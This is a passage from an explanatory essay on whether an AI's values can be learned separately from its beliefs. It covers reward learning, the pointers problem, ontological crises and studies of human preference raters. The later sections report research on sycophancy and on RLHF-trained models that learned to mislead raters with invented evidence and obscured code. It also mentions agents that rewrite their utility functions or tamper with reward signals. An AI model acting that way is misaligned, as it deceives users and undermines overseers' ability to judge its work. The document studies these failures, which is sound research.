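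The sensitivity theorems are consistent with the alignment theorem because they apply to learners that observe actions and assume something about the beliefs behind them. Marklund and Van Roy's learner estimates the person's expectations from comparisons, so it doesn't assume a transition function that could be wrong. Showing Nina and Omar finished cases would quickly reveal the difference between them, because neither would need to predict whether the antibiotic works. The weak point is the assumption about how people score clips. If raters judge decisions by cumulative advantage instead, their false transition function gets into the learned reward again.

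The results of Lang and colleagues and of Lang and Forré are more vulnerable to error because the learner needs to know what raters believe. In the software example, misjudging the rater's confidence by 10 percentage points was enough to make a silent failure seem harmless. Developers can reduce this risk by asking raters what they think happened, or by including cases where the developers already know what raters will notice.

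When several reward functions still fit the data, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. Suppose the true chance of recovery is 0.6 and the system can't tell whether it is advising Nina or the more moderate Omar. Recommending the antibiotic could mean a loss of 2 for Omar, while recommending rest could mean a loss of 1 for Nina, so the system should recommend rest. The developer also learns that the loss from the remaining ambiguity is at most 1, which helps in deciding whether to collect more data. But that guarantee holds only if the person's true reward function is among the candidates, and a wrong assumption about the person's beliefs can exclude it.

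## The argument that values are defined in terms of beliefs

The proofs about recovering values assume that the person and the learner describe the world in the same terms. The mistaken rater is wrong about antibiotics, but "recovery" means the same thing to the rater, the developer and the machine. If it didn't, a learner could work out that the rater values something at 10 and still not know what to produce. Some researchers think this problem is general, because people define what they want in terms of their own picture of the world, and a machine may have a better picture in which those things don't appear.

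### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) begins with an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. The person would hate that world, but the pictures don't show the killing, so the person ranks it the same as a world without a genocide. A few pictures from other worlds show mass graves, probably in news broadcasts, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that the person wants genocides kept out of the news.

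The obvious remedy is to have the machine pursue what the person really cares about instead of what the person can see, but people can care about things that don't exist. Someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to be happy, and merely believing that they are happy would not satisfy that value. Wentworth says that asking whether values are satisfied outside the world model that defines them is a "type error", a programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input.

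He states the problem for an ideal reasoner who chooses the action with the highest E[u(X)], where X is the set of variables in the reasoner's own world model. Most of these are latent variables, which people infer rather than observe directly, such as trees, cars and other people's moods. The reasoner may never learn their true values. For example, someone who pays to have their name etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft would mind if an engineer removed the plaque just before launch, even though they would never find out.

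A machine designed to help this person can use the person's world model and repeat the person's mistakes, or use its own better model, which may lack some of the inputs to u. Asking the person to rank actions instead of pictures doesn't help, because the person then has to predict the results with the same faulty model. A premodern thinker's model, for example, may not have included genetic engineering.

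The ghost example is a thought experiment about an extreme case. Wentworth accepts that many concepts match something in the world. Examining one tree tells an observer about other trees, so even an alien with a very different world model would have reason to notice the pattern. Most of what people ask machines for involves concepts that, like "tree", match something real. Language models also learn from human writing, so they have a good chance of acquiring human concepts along with better ones. The problem is likely to be worst for concepts such as wellbeing or consciousness, where people have no settled account of what they are referring to.

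The argument also shows only that values depend on concepts, which is a weaker claim than the slogan "values depend on beliefs" suggests. To want to recover from a cold, the mistaken rater needs the concept of recovery but doesn't need any particular opinion about antibiotics. So the pointers problem mainly counts against keeping values and beliefs in separate parts of a system. Programmers can store a person's values in a separate file, but nobody can interpret the file without the world model that defines its terms. The problem also makes it harder to recover values separately from beliefs, since a learner has to recover the terms as well as the numbers assigned to them. Values and beliefs can still change independently as long as new facts don't change the terms.

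### Learning that there are no ghosts

Abram Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) asks why the ghost case should be a problem. If there are no ghosts, nobody has to make them happy. If the person already has a view about how to live in a world without ghosts, a machine that understands the person well enough can follow that view.

Demski therefore makes the case harder. Imagine a person who tries above all to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and who explains honesty, diligence and the wrongness of murdering relatives in terms of what the ghosts want. On learning that there are no ghosts, this person might:

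- keep the values and drop the explanation, so that lying is still wrong;
- drop everything the ghosts used to justify, which leaves physical pleasure, beauty and dancing;
- keep some of the values and drop others, by asking which they would have held anyway and which the belief in ghosts had warped.

Correctly predicting the person's reaction would not settle what the machine should do, because the person doesn't trust that reaction in advance. Demski concludes that the person needs philosophical help.

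The example is a problem for any definition of values as what someone wants regardless of the facts. By that definition, if the person drops honesty after the discovery, it was only a means to pleasing ghosts, just as the antibiotic was a means to getting well. If the person keeps it, it was a value all along. But before the discovery, the person may never have had a reason to separate being honest from pleasing ghosts, and might keep honesty or drop it depending on who they talked to first. In that case, no amount of data would be enough to recover the person's values separately from their beliefs, because there was no definite answer about whether honesty was one of those values.

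The selective reaction also depends on beliefs about where values come from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, consider how arguments that challenge values by appealing to their evolutionary origins bear on alignment. If these arguments succeed, a purely historical discovery can give someone a reason to abandon a value. That would count against the claim that values and beliefs can change independently, even when everyone's vocabulary stays the same. A follower of Hume would reply that the discovery matters only to someone who already cares about where their values came from.

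Most concepts don't turn out to be as empty as "ghost". Demski's more realistic example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a group of problems that reinforce one another. A machine with a detailed model of those problems might have no variable for depression. It shouldn't then try to convince people that their depression has gone, and it would treat them badly if it fell back on the cruder model of a single condition.

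Wentworth suggests finding the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and that a machine should then recognise the failure instead of using the least bad one. Demski would have the machine use whichever models people believe track the things they care about. Patients already do something like this when they accept that an outstanding psychiatrist can judge the severity of their depression better than they can. The approach is sensible, but it has a drawback for anyone who wants to keep values apart from beliefs, because the machine's goals then depend on people's opinions about expertise. If a patient trusts a quack, for example, the machine will adopt the quack's idea of depression.

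### Carrying a goal to a new ontology

The same difficulty can arise inside a single machine. A world model's ontology is the set of objects and properties it uses to describe the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, where its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may not contain atoms, and its utility function would then be undefined. Defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings would avoid this, because that definition still applies whatever the agent learns about physics. De Blanc rejects this solution because builders care about the outside world, and an agent that cares only about a signal may tamper with it.

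His own method translates each state s of the new ontology into a probability distribution φ over the states o of the old one. The new utility is then an average of the old:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o)

To find φ, he also looks for a second map, from old states to new ones, and he wants each model to be usable in place of the other. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting the result of an action there and translating that result back should give an answer close to what the new model predicts directly. Both models should also predict the same sensor readings. A program searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

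De Blanc tried it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. The agent can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It wants to be at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five cells. The two right-hand columns below apply the best map from ten runs of his program to that goal, and to a different goal of standing in the old second cell from the left:

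| New cell | Old cell it corresponds to | Worth if the goal was the right end | Worth if the goal was the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

When the goal is the right end, the map gives the expected result. When the goal is the second cell, it assigns full value to cell 2 and about half to cell 3, in the middle of the corridor. Whether that is right depends on why someone wanted the agent in the second cell. Cell 3 should be worth nothing if the point was to stand one step from the left end, but it might be the best place of all if the point was to be out of sight of both ends. The map can't depend on that reason, because de Blanc requires it to depend only on the structure of the two models, so it translates every goal in the same way.

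De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc and says it is computationally impractical for large ontologies. Still, it shows that an ontological crisis needn't destroy a goal. The goal is damaged only where the old concept splits or disappears, and there the agent needs something beyond predictive accuracy to decide what the goal now means. These cases are direct evidence against the claim that values and beliefs can change independently, since a better description of the world forces a choice about values.

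A review posted below Wentworth's essay proposes a design that needs no later translation. The programmers define reward on a deliberately loose model that the agent can't change, and each hypothesis the agent considers includes its own map to that model. For the corridor, the loose model might have only three states (left end, middle and right end) and leave open how many steps it takes to cross the middle. A four-cell hypothesis maps cells 2 and 3 to "middle", a five-cell hypothesis maps cells 2, 3 and 4 to it, and the right end has a reward of 1 in both. The agent can then learn the length of the corridor without its goal changing.

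The drawback is that the agent can only consider hypotheses that fit the fixed model, so its designers have to make the model broad enough for the true hypothesis to fit. If the design is used to help a person, the machine should start from that person's prior beliefs, so that trusting it makes sense from the person's point of view, but then it is hard to see how it could do better than the person. According to the review, the machine can do better because it has different means of observing and acting, including access to a computer.

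### Goals that stay fixed and goals that follow the model

Another reply is that designers can stop an agent's values from drifting. Tom Everitt and colleagues' *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes agents by the utility function they use to judge the future. A "hedonistic" medical robot judges the future by whatever function it will have by then, so it has a reason to adopt one that gives every outcome the highest score. A "realistic" robot foresees that it would stop treating patients if it adopted such a function, judges that future by its current function, and keeps the function it has. Such an agent need not adopt the values of the people around it, however much it learns about them.

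This is a good answer to the worry that learning facts will by itself corrupt a machine's goals, but it doesn't answer de Blanc's argument. A utility function that covers only the old states assigns no values to the new ones, even if the agent never changes it.

Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes an agent with a fixed goal and a changing model of its environment. The agent has no reason to change its utility function, but that function is the output of a procedure applied to the learned model, so the agent's account of human values improves as the model becomes more accurate. Hibbard also points out that an agent can use its present model to judge a proposed change in its utility function, but not to judge whether a more accurate model would be better. New facts can change the procedure's output but not the procedure itself. The design therefore relies on the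 procedure still identifying human values correctly in a model that its designers have never seen.

### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the theorem about planners and reward functions, has spent several years studying this kind of model change, which he calls *model splintering*. His August 2020 post, *Technical model refinement formalism*, defines a model by a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. Splintering is a move from one such model to another, after which a goal defined by the old features may no longer have a clear meaning.

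In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong describes gains in capability as changes in a world model. He expects the result to go "hideously wrong" if the model changes while the goal stays as people naively defined it. In his toy example, pictures of smiling people have the word "happy" written across them, and pictures of unsmiling people have the word "sad". In these pictures, a smile and the word "happy" are interchangeable. Once a system learns that anyone can write "happy" on a picture of a miserable person, its goal could be either the smile or the word, and the old pictures fit both.

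In the post *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (31 August 2026), Armstrong argues that goals are harder than beliefs to carry over when concepts change. Scientists refined the concept of heat and threw out vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special life force, and their predictions improved both times. A machine with the goal of avoiding human suffering can't throw out the concept of suffering in the same way, and has to redefine and extend it instead. Armstrong thinks a machine with unlimited observation and computing power could get its predictions right, but that extending a value would still involve moral choices that observation can't settle.

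He exaggerates the contrast a little, since people do sometimes discard concepts they used to live by, such as ritual purity or family honour. But they argue on moral grounds about whether to do so, and predictive failure alone wouldn't settle the question. If values were just more beliefs, enough data could settle them, so his argument supports distinguishing values from beliefs even though it counts against the idea that the two can change independently.

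The post also restates Armstrong's claim that researchers probably can't decompose alignment into smaller, simpler problems. If he is right, most designs that assign values to one component and prediction to another would have a problem, because each component would need the other's help whenever the situation was new. Armstrong says that his overall case rests on a judgement call that problems such as these belong together, and he proposes to test it by trying to solve them. The argument from splintering supports the narrower claim that separate components can work well in familiar conditions, but that people need some way to repair the connection between them when the terms change. Experiments are needed to find out how often trained systems fail when that happens.

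### Concepts that describe and evaluate at once

Philosophers have a different reason to doubt that values and beliefs can be cleanly separated. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams discussed "thick" ethical concepts, such as treachery, brutality and courage. Facts about what someone did determine whether such a concept applies, and applying it usually gives people a reason to act or to disapprove. "Good" and "right" are thin concepts, because they evaluate an action without describing it in much detail.

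Hilary Putnam made "cruel" the best-known example in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). A historian who writes that a certain king was unusually cruel is reporting a fact about the king and criticising him at once. R. M. Hare and others had proposed splitting such words into a description and a separate judgement, so that "cruel" would mean that an action causes deep suffering and that it is wrong. Putnam answered that "causes deep suffering" doesn't pick out the cruel actions. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain without being cruel, while someone who deliberately leads a gifted young person to waste their talent can be very cruel without causing any obvious pain. A person who didn't understand what people find objectionable about cruelty couldn't predict which new cases those people would call cruel.

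If Putnam is right, this counts against recovering beliefs and values separately. A developer who wants a purely factual world model can't get one by deleting the evaluations from human descriptions, because nobody knows how to write down what would remain. The words "abuse", "exploitation" and "harm" also mix description with evaluation, and they appear throughout the written principles that companies use to train language models.

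The argument is weaker against independent change, for a reason Williams himself gave. He thought a perceptive anthropologist could learn to use a community's thick concepts accurately, and anticipate new uses, without sharing the values behind them. A machine might do the same. It would need a good model of what people find objectionable, but that model would consist of beliefs about people, much like the robot's beliefs about θ in an assistance game. The machine could predict perfectly that people would call a plan cruel and still have no inclination to avoid the plan. Developers may or may not want such a machine, but it shows that a system could understand a value without having it.

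### How much evidence is enough

Values may also affect what an agent believes. In a 1953 paper, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner argued that no evidence completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when they have enough to accept it. He argued that this decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient needs stronger evidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis, or rejecting a true one, *inductive risk*.

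The arithmetic is simple. Let p be the probability that a product is safe, L the loss from passing a dangerous one and M the loss from rejecting a safe one. Passing it is the better choice when

p > L / (L + M)

If L is 1,000 times M, as it might be for the drug, the inspector should demand a probability above 99.9%. If L is only twice M, as it might be for the buckles, 67% is enough.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept any hypothesis. They can report its probability and let whoever has to act weigh the possible losses. Bengio's Scientist AI divides the work in the same way. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9. That objection seems weak by itself, since a scientist can report a rough figure and say how uncertain it is.

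Heather Douglas's version is harder to avoid. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), she showed that such decisions come up long before anyone reports a conclusion. In one of her cases, experts examined the same liver slides from rats given dioxin, a toxic chemical, and counted different numbers of tumours because many of the slides were borderline. A pathologist who is mainly afraid of missing a cancer risk will reasonably count more borderline slides as tumours than one who is mainly afraid of a false alarm.

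A world model trained on such counts would absorb the pathologists' values. Suppose a certain kind of slide really shows a tumour 30% of the time. A cautious pathologist who records a tumour whenever the chance is above 20% will mark all of these slides positive, while one who uses a threshold of 50% will mark them all negative. A network trained on the cautious pathologist's labels will predict a tumour on these slides with near certainty, and no one could tell from its output that the figure reflects a fear of missing cancers. So a component that contains only predictions can still contain values, and if the laboratory's priorities change, the next world model it trains will change too.

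Developers can reduce the problem by asking experts for probabilities instead of verdicts, and by checking the model against later outcomes. These remedies work best where there are many outcomes to check. Developers still have to make other choices, such as which facts are worth collecting. Wishful thinking is still unreasonable, though. Douglas herself holds that values may help decide how much evidence to require but must not replace evidence. For example, the fear of cancer justifies recording a tumour on weaker evidence, but it doesn't make a tumour more likely.

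### Lewis on desire as belief

All these arguments bring values and beliefs closer together, but David Lewis argued in *Desire as Belief* (1988) and its 1996 sequel that the two can't merge completely. He opposed the view that a rational person desires something exactly as much as they believe it to be good. On that view, a machine would need no separate values, because its beliefs about what is good would determine what it desires.

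Lewis's proof uses Jeffrey's decision theory. Write des(A) for how much someone desires A, P for their degrees of belief and G for the proposition that A would be good. In the simplest version, where things are either good or not, the main step combines two assumptions:

- Desire as belief: des(A) = P(G), and this stays true whatever the person learns.
- Invariance: learning that A is true doesn't change des(A).

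If learning A leaves des(A) alone, it must leave P(G) alone too. So P(G | A) has to equal P(G), which means that A can never be evidence for or against its own goodness. But ordinary evidence can easily break that equality. Let A be that Lena takes a certain medicine, and suppose she starts out thinking all four combinations equally likely. Then a pharmacist tells her that she will be able to get the medicine only if it comes from a bad batch:

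| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| She takes it and it is good to take | 1/4 | 0 |
| She takes it and it isn't | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She doesn't take it but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She doesn't take it and it wouldn't have been | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Her belief that the medicine would be good is now 1/3, so desire as belief sets her desire for it at 1/3. But it isn't good in any of the possibilities in which she takes it. If she learned that she was going to take it, her desire would have to fall to 0, which invariance doesn't allow.

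Philosophers disagree about the proof. Byrne and Hájek proved a stronger version in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), but thought opponents could avoid its conclusion, for example by adopting causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause rather than what it is evidence for. J. R. G. Williams replied in *Counterfactual desire as belief* (2010) that versions of the argument can be made under most formulations of causal decision theory, and that the exception has faults of its own. Douglas Ian Campbell thinks the argument is unsound by Lewis's own principles.

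In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson criticize invariance, showing that it conflicts with the standard formulation of Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis was using. That formulation gives every certain truth a desirability of 0, so anything a person wants must lose its desirability once they are sure of it. Bradley and Stefánsson also point out that followers of Hume and their opponents might both want some version of desire as belief to be true, so refuting one version wouldn't settle the older dispute between them.

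*Desire, belief and expectation* (Broome, 1991) gives the most useful response for alignment, and one of the earliest. It argues that both sides should accept the slightly different view that a rational person desires things in proportion to their *expected* goodness. This view is consistent with decision theory. If Lena calculates expected goodness from the possibilities in which she takes the medicine, her desire is 0 as soon as she hears from the pharmacist, and the contradiction doesn't arise.

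An assistance game has this form, since the robot prefers an action to the extent that it expects the action to serve θ. Lewis's proof is therefore no objection to the design, but the robot's preferences can be coherent and still change whenever its beliefs about people change.

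## Studies of human raters: how beliefs enter preference data

Raters can be wrong about the facts in a system's answers and about the system they are helping to train. Studies of human raters show that both kinds of belief affect preference data, but provide much less evidence about how many labels would change if raters' mistakes were corrected.

### Beliefs about what the system can do

Dandekar and colleagues, who gave the example of the car on the cliff road, also propose a formula for such cases. The usual cumulative advantage score assumes that the rater expects the system to act perfectly after each action. Their *belief-based preference model* assumes that the rater imagines some policy b for the trained system, and scores a clip by

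Score = Σ γ^t × [Q_b(s_t, a_t) − V_b(s_t)]

Q_b and V_b measure future reward in the same way as Q\* and V\*, except that the system follows b instead of acting optimally. Choices again follow the Bradley–Terry model. Two raters with the same reward function can therefore give opposite labels. Suppose a safe action is worth 0, and after a risky one the system either wins 10 or loses 10. A rater who expects the system to win 60% of the time values the risky action at 2, while a rater who expects it to win 40% of the time values it at −2.

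In this theory, the ideal belief is whichever one would produce the best trained system from the pairs that raters compare. Raters should assume perfect behaviour only if the system can learn it. If a rater misjudges the worth of one action by δ, relative to the ideal belief, the trained system's expected return falls by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

With δ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 20, even if the system spends all its time in the state where the rater was wrong. If it spends only 5% of its discounted time there, the loss is at most 1. The proof covers one-step clips, raters who never choose at random, and systems that store a separate action for each state. Language models don't meet the last condition, because training on one question changes their answers to others.

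Dandekar and colleagues then simulated raters on a 7 × 7 grid with a goal and two cliff cells. The system made a fixed share of its moves at random, and the raters assumed a share that was sometimes wrong. The table gives the average return after training:

| Random moves the raters assumed | Actually 0% | Actually 10% | Actually 30% | Actually 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
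| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns, though only narrowly in the 30% column. When the system made 10% of its moves at random, raters who assumed it made none did better than raters who knew the truth. Larger mistakes weren't always worse, either. With a perfect system, assuming 50% did about as much harm as assuming 10%. The simulation therefore suggests that accurate beliefs generally help, but not always.

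To see whether real people behave like this, the researchers asked participants to compare 15 pairs of simulated driving videos, all showing legal driving. In one pair, the car overtook a slow vehicle in one video and stayed behind it in the other. Before making the comparisons, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the rest saw no video.

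Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the analysis used 138 of them, 46 in each group. People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta was 0.31, which the paper calls a small effect. It means that in a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash was 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the participants who saw no video.

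There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the analysis kept only answers given with extreme confidence, and the videos may have affected which pairs people felt confident about. If so, the answers being compared were partly about different pairs. Second, the crash video may have changed more than beliefs about the car, since people who have just watched a collision may mind collisions more. GPT-4 rated participants' written comments as describing the car as less safe after the crash video, so beliefs about the car probably did change. But the design doesn't rule out that people also came to care more about safety.

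*Bias in the Loop* (2025) found no strong or lasting effect of early impressions when people checked labels suggested by an AI. This may differ from the driving study's result because these people could look for each error themselves, whereas the driving study's participants had to guess what the car would do after the video ended. But people who liked AI less caught more of its mistakes, although over half the participants skipped the attitude survey.

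Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative samples of the system's current behaviour before they give labels. This seems sensible, but it would have to be repeated as the system changes, because a label that suits a clumsy driver may not suit a skilled one. Preference data can therefore go out of date even if the raters' values never change.

### Agreement with the user

Much of the research on factual beliefs concerns sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's view even when it is false. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as politeness, truthfulness and fit with the user's views. The researchers then estimated how much each feature mattered:

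P(A over B) = σ(Σ α_i φ_i)

Here φ_i is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. The weight α_i measures the feature's influence, and σ turns the sum into a probability. This simple model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices left out of its training data, about as many as a much larger network trained on the same data. A single feature changed the probability by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most influential features, but raters also favoured truthful answers.

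Users are often right, however, and then an answer that matches their views is also a good answer. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claims were valid before scoring how far the answers agreed with them. They applied this to three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. Community Alignment collects choices from people in five countries. The table gives percentages of pairs, and "agrees wrongly" means that an answer goes along with a claim it should have corrected or qualified:

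| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Chosen answer less agreeable | Only chosen answer agrees wrongly | Only rejected answer agrees wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

When exactly one of two answers wrongly agreed with the user, raters chose it about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50%, the rate expected by chance, in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena users were harder on the opposite mistake. When exactly one answer wrongly challenged a valid claim, they rejected it about 74% of the time.

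These results weaken the popular explanation that models flatter people because raters generally reward flattery. But the averages hide some strong effects in parts of the data. On false claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena users chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, while Community Alignment users favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. The language model used for scoring is also a weak point. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried two other models, any two of the three matched on which answer was more agreeable in only 54–61% of pairs. With all three models' scores, raters still leaned towards agreement in every dataset.

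Neither analysis shows why a rater chose the agreeable answer, but a second experiment by Sharma and colleagues offers some evidence. They collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to someone who held one of them, one that corrected the mistake with an explanation and one that agreed persuasively. The misconception was presented as someone else's, so the agreeable reply didn't flatter the crowdworkers' own views, and they couldn't look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. This suggests that some raters choose sycophantic answers because they find them convincing. The researchers made the test deliberately hard by picking each persuasive reply from 4,096 attempts.

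### Confident wording

Raters' beliefs about an answer also depend on how it sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make language models answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer was assertive. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers marked more.

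The crowdworkers were answering a question of fact, so a liking for confident prose can't fully explain their mistakes. They seem to have taken confidence as a sign of accuracy. However, the comparison treats the researchers' own judgements as correct and leaves out the model's refusals to help, which the cautious instructions made much more common.

In another part of the study, one group marked ten types of error in 900 outputs, and a different group rated the overall quality of the same outputs from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The raters may not have cared about accuracy, or they may not have noticed the errors. In either case, a reward model trained on the scores would learn to penalize factual errors only lightly, but fact-checking would help only the raters who had missed them.

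### Raters misled by the system they trained

Training a model can make its raters' beliefs less accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

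| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Passage, reward model trained on this task | 6.0 | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% and 45.7% | up 18.3 percentage points |

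The models barely became more accurate, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. In the second row, people ended up doing worse than chance. After training, the model defended wrong answers with invented or carefully selected evidence. The programs it wrote became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for.

The researchers did not tell the models to mislead anyone, although the programming reward came close to encouraging it. They had noticed that people usually test a program with two or three simple cases, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. The models were also small even for 2024, and raters had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The size of the effect may therefore be different for current systems and for raters who have more time.

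The result is a particular problem for methods that infer a person's values by modelling what the person believes. A developer might measure how often raters miss an error and correct the labels accordingly, but raters would miss errors more often after training, so the correction would be too small.

### Labels made with fact-checking help

If false beliefs distort labels, raters who can check facts should produce better data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of having people relabel preference data. They trained a reward model on each resulting dataset and averaged its benchmark scores. The starting model averaged 71.0. The average rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 when they also saw notes on the type of task and what a good answer would need, and to 74.2 under the full procedure, which required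 a search engine for factual questions.

The first gain is too small to mean much, since the three batches of data could differ by up to 0.6 points before anyone relabelled them. The gain from the full procedure is much larger than that, but the procedure also let annotators consult language models, had a language model run their code, and gave them detailed rules for each type of task. It probably also made them work more slowly and carefully. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from correcting false beliefs. Its results are also benchmark scores, which don't show how many labels changed.

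### Four sources of a wrong label

Suppose a user with a cold says that antibiotics will help, and a rater prefers the answer that agrees. The rater may have:

- a false belief that antibiotics cure colds;
- a taste for agreement, and so a preference for the friendlier answer despite knowing the facts;
- clicked without reading properly;
- no settled preference, so that another wording or another day would have produced a different label.

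Whether the mistaken rater's label counts as wrong depends on what it is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who stand in for a system's designers from raters whose answers serve as evidence, either about the facts or about what a community thinks. The label is bad evidence about medicine, but it may be good evidence of what the public believes about antibiotics.

Each source should respond differently to a few simple tests:

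| Test | False belief | Taste for agreement | Inattention | No settled preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again later | Same label | Same label | Often changes | Often changes |
| Include a pair with an obvious answer | Passes | Passes | Often fails | Passes |
| Remove the user's opinion from the question | Same label | Label changes | Random | May change |
| Correct the fact | Label changes | Same label | Random | May change, even after irrelevant information |

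Inattention is the easiest to deal with if it is random. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a careless label as a coin toss. If the mistaken rater, who picks the antibiotic answer about 88% of the time when careful, pays attention to only 70% of pairs, the rate falls to 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 77%. Such carelessness pulls the rate towards 50% but can't reverse the majority, so more labels will fix it. A false belief moves the rate from 12% to 88%, and more labels from people who share the belief only make the wrong result look more certain. Careless labels may not always be random, though. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could push many raters in the same direction, but it presents only a plan for testing the idea and no data yet.

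Asking the same question twice exposes careless raters, but a careful rater who finds the two answers equally good will also be inconsistent. Attention checks help to separate the two. The crowdworkers studied by Hosking and colleagues passed theirs more than 97% of the time but still missed factual errors. Those checks only required people to notice an answer that belonged to a different question, which takes far less effort than checking a fact. Records of how people read may be more informative. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with one another, while going back and forth between the two answers, which probably reflects indecision rather than carelessness, was more common among those who disagreed.

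There is good evidence that many raters have no settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in one dataset in which the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases to a lack of any real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. This classification is less certain than the inconsistency, because it depends partly on whether the content seemed worth having an opinion about. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone does not explain the inconsistency, because it persists among raters who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that raters did not notice when experimenters swapped their recorded preferences.

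Consistency tests don't detect false beliefs that raters hold firmly. Someone who firmly believes that antibiotics cure colds will give the same label next month, in any wording and in either order. Filtering out inconsistent raters therefore leaves such beliefs in the data and could increase their share.

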